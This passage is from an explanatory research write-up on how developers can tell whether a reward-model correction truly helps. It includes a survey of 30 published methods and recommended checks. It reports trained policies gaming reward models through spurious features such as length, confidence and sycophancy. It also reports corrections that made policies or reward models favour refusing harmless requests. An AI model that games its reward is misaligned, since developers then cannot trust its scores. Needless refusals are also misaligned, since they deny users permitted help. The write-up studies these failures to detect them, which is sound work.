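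Under the theorem, developers cannot certify a correction with a public benchmark alone, because a benchmark uses the same responses whichever policy they plan to train. The theorem does not rule out learning something before training.

### Measuring the trained policies

The second theorem shows that developers can always tell the outcomes apart if they know the true return and the average of every spurious feature for the policies trained with and without the correction. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes.

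Nobody can measure the true return for a general chatbot. If developers could easily measure it for every response, they would train on it directly. They have to rely on a substitute, such as a set of factual questions or a panel of judges, and their choice can change the conclusion. In the length-penalty experiment at λ = 8, accuracy fell on open-ended trivia but not on multiple-choice questions. The result is therefore harmful substitution if trivia accuracy is treated as the true reward, but a harmless shift in confidence if multiple-choice accuracy is used instead.

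A judge can also miss the same flaws as the reward, as the judges that used the training rubric did in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend a judge whose instructions are independent of the training reward.

The theorem also assumes that developers have listed every spurious feature. If they left out confidence, row 2 of the table would look like a plain success and row 3 like overcorrection. The sign of the change in true return would still be correct, so an incomplete list is less dangerous than a poor substitute for the true reward. But if the substitute does not vary with confidence either, the developers would miss the harm altogether.

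In practice, any list of features to measure will be incomplete. Few people would have thought to count stories containing the word "galactic" before Baldo and colleagues' policy began using it in nearly all of its stories. Lamparth and colleagues concede that their method can rule out substitution only among the features measured.

### What 30 published methods measured

Lamparth and colleagues checked 30 published works on reward corrections against this standard, and none provided enough evidence to certify a success.

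| Evidence about the policy | Works |
|---|---|
| True return falls in at least one setting | 5 |
| True return rises, but other features are not fully measured | 12 |
| No separate measurement of the correction's effect on the true return | 13 |

The first group includes the two re-tested corrections, which failed only in the re-test. It also includes a length penalty for direct preference optimisation by Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024). In one setting for summarising forum posts, GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries to the dataset's preferred summaries about 56% of the time without the penalty and about 45% with it. Park and colleagues described the drop as not statistically significant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was. Each figure came from one training run.

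ODIN, the reward model with a separate output for length, belongs to the second group. In the original paper, it produced better policies at the same response length. In a later replication by Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), a judge preferred the ODIN policy in 28% of comparisons and the uncorrected one in 31%, but the replication did not match response lengths. In another study in this group, refusals of harmless prompts rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points.

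In the third group, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted a reward model's training pairs to improve its performance on a benchmark. Accuracy on one part of the safety test fell by 44 percentage points. They found that the reweighting had reduced the influence of pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal, so the new reward model favoured refusals of harmless requests. They did not train a policy on it, but doing so would probably encourage needless refusals.

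A method that fails the survey's standard may still work well, because the standard requires researchers to declare a list of spurious features and measure all of them, which hardly anyone had been asked to do. The survey shows that we cannot tell from the published evidence which methods work well and which only replaced one bias with another.

### Checks on a new correction

Based on these findings, Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers apply both the original and the corrected reward to the same starting model, using best-of-N or a short training run, and compare the resulting responses. The comparison should cover at least length, confidence and sycophancy, along with the target trait and a measure of quality.

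Researchers should repeat the comparison with a starting model from a different family, because the four rows in the proof differ only in the starting model. If they fitted the correction to an audit set, they should refit it to another, such as one with human instead of AI judgements, and see whether the outcome changes. They should also report how the correction changes the spread of the scores.

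When the true return does not improve, the next step is to test partial corrections of different sizes. Suppose users prefer answers of typical length, so the true reward is −(length²), where length is measured relative to the typical length. The original reward gives a policy with a mean length of 0.4, and the full correction lowers the mean by 1, to −0.6. The spread of lengths stays the same, so the true return changes only with the square of the mean.

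| Share of the correction applied | Mean length | True return, apart from a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4 | −0.16 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.3 | −0.09 |
| 100% | −0.6 | −0.36 |

Developers who tested only the full correction would see the true return fall by 0.20 and might abandon the idea, although applying 40% of the correction would raise the return by 0.16. Lamparth and colleagues advise publishing the whole curve, because it shows whether the correction was too strong or removed a useful trait.

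With reinforcement learning, each point on the curve needs its own training run, and preferably several. Best-of-N takes much less compute for corrections that act on the scores, because developers can generate and score the candidates once, then recalculate which response scores highest as they vary the correction. The result is only a rough guide to full training, since a trained policy can produce responses that do not appear among 64 candidates.

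Detecting small effects also requires large tests. With accuracy near 50%, comparing two policies to within 2 percentage points takes about 4,800 questions per policy, before allowing for differences between training runs. Those differences can be larger than the sampling error, as the four runs at λ = 8 showed.

The list of features should grow as developers learn what the policy does. Automated searches can suggest traits that a particular reward model overrates, and Lamparth and colleagues recommend using these searches to extend the list. The searches test the reward model on a fixed set of responses, so developers still have to check whether the trained policy has learned each trait.
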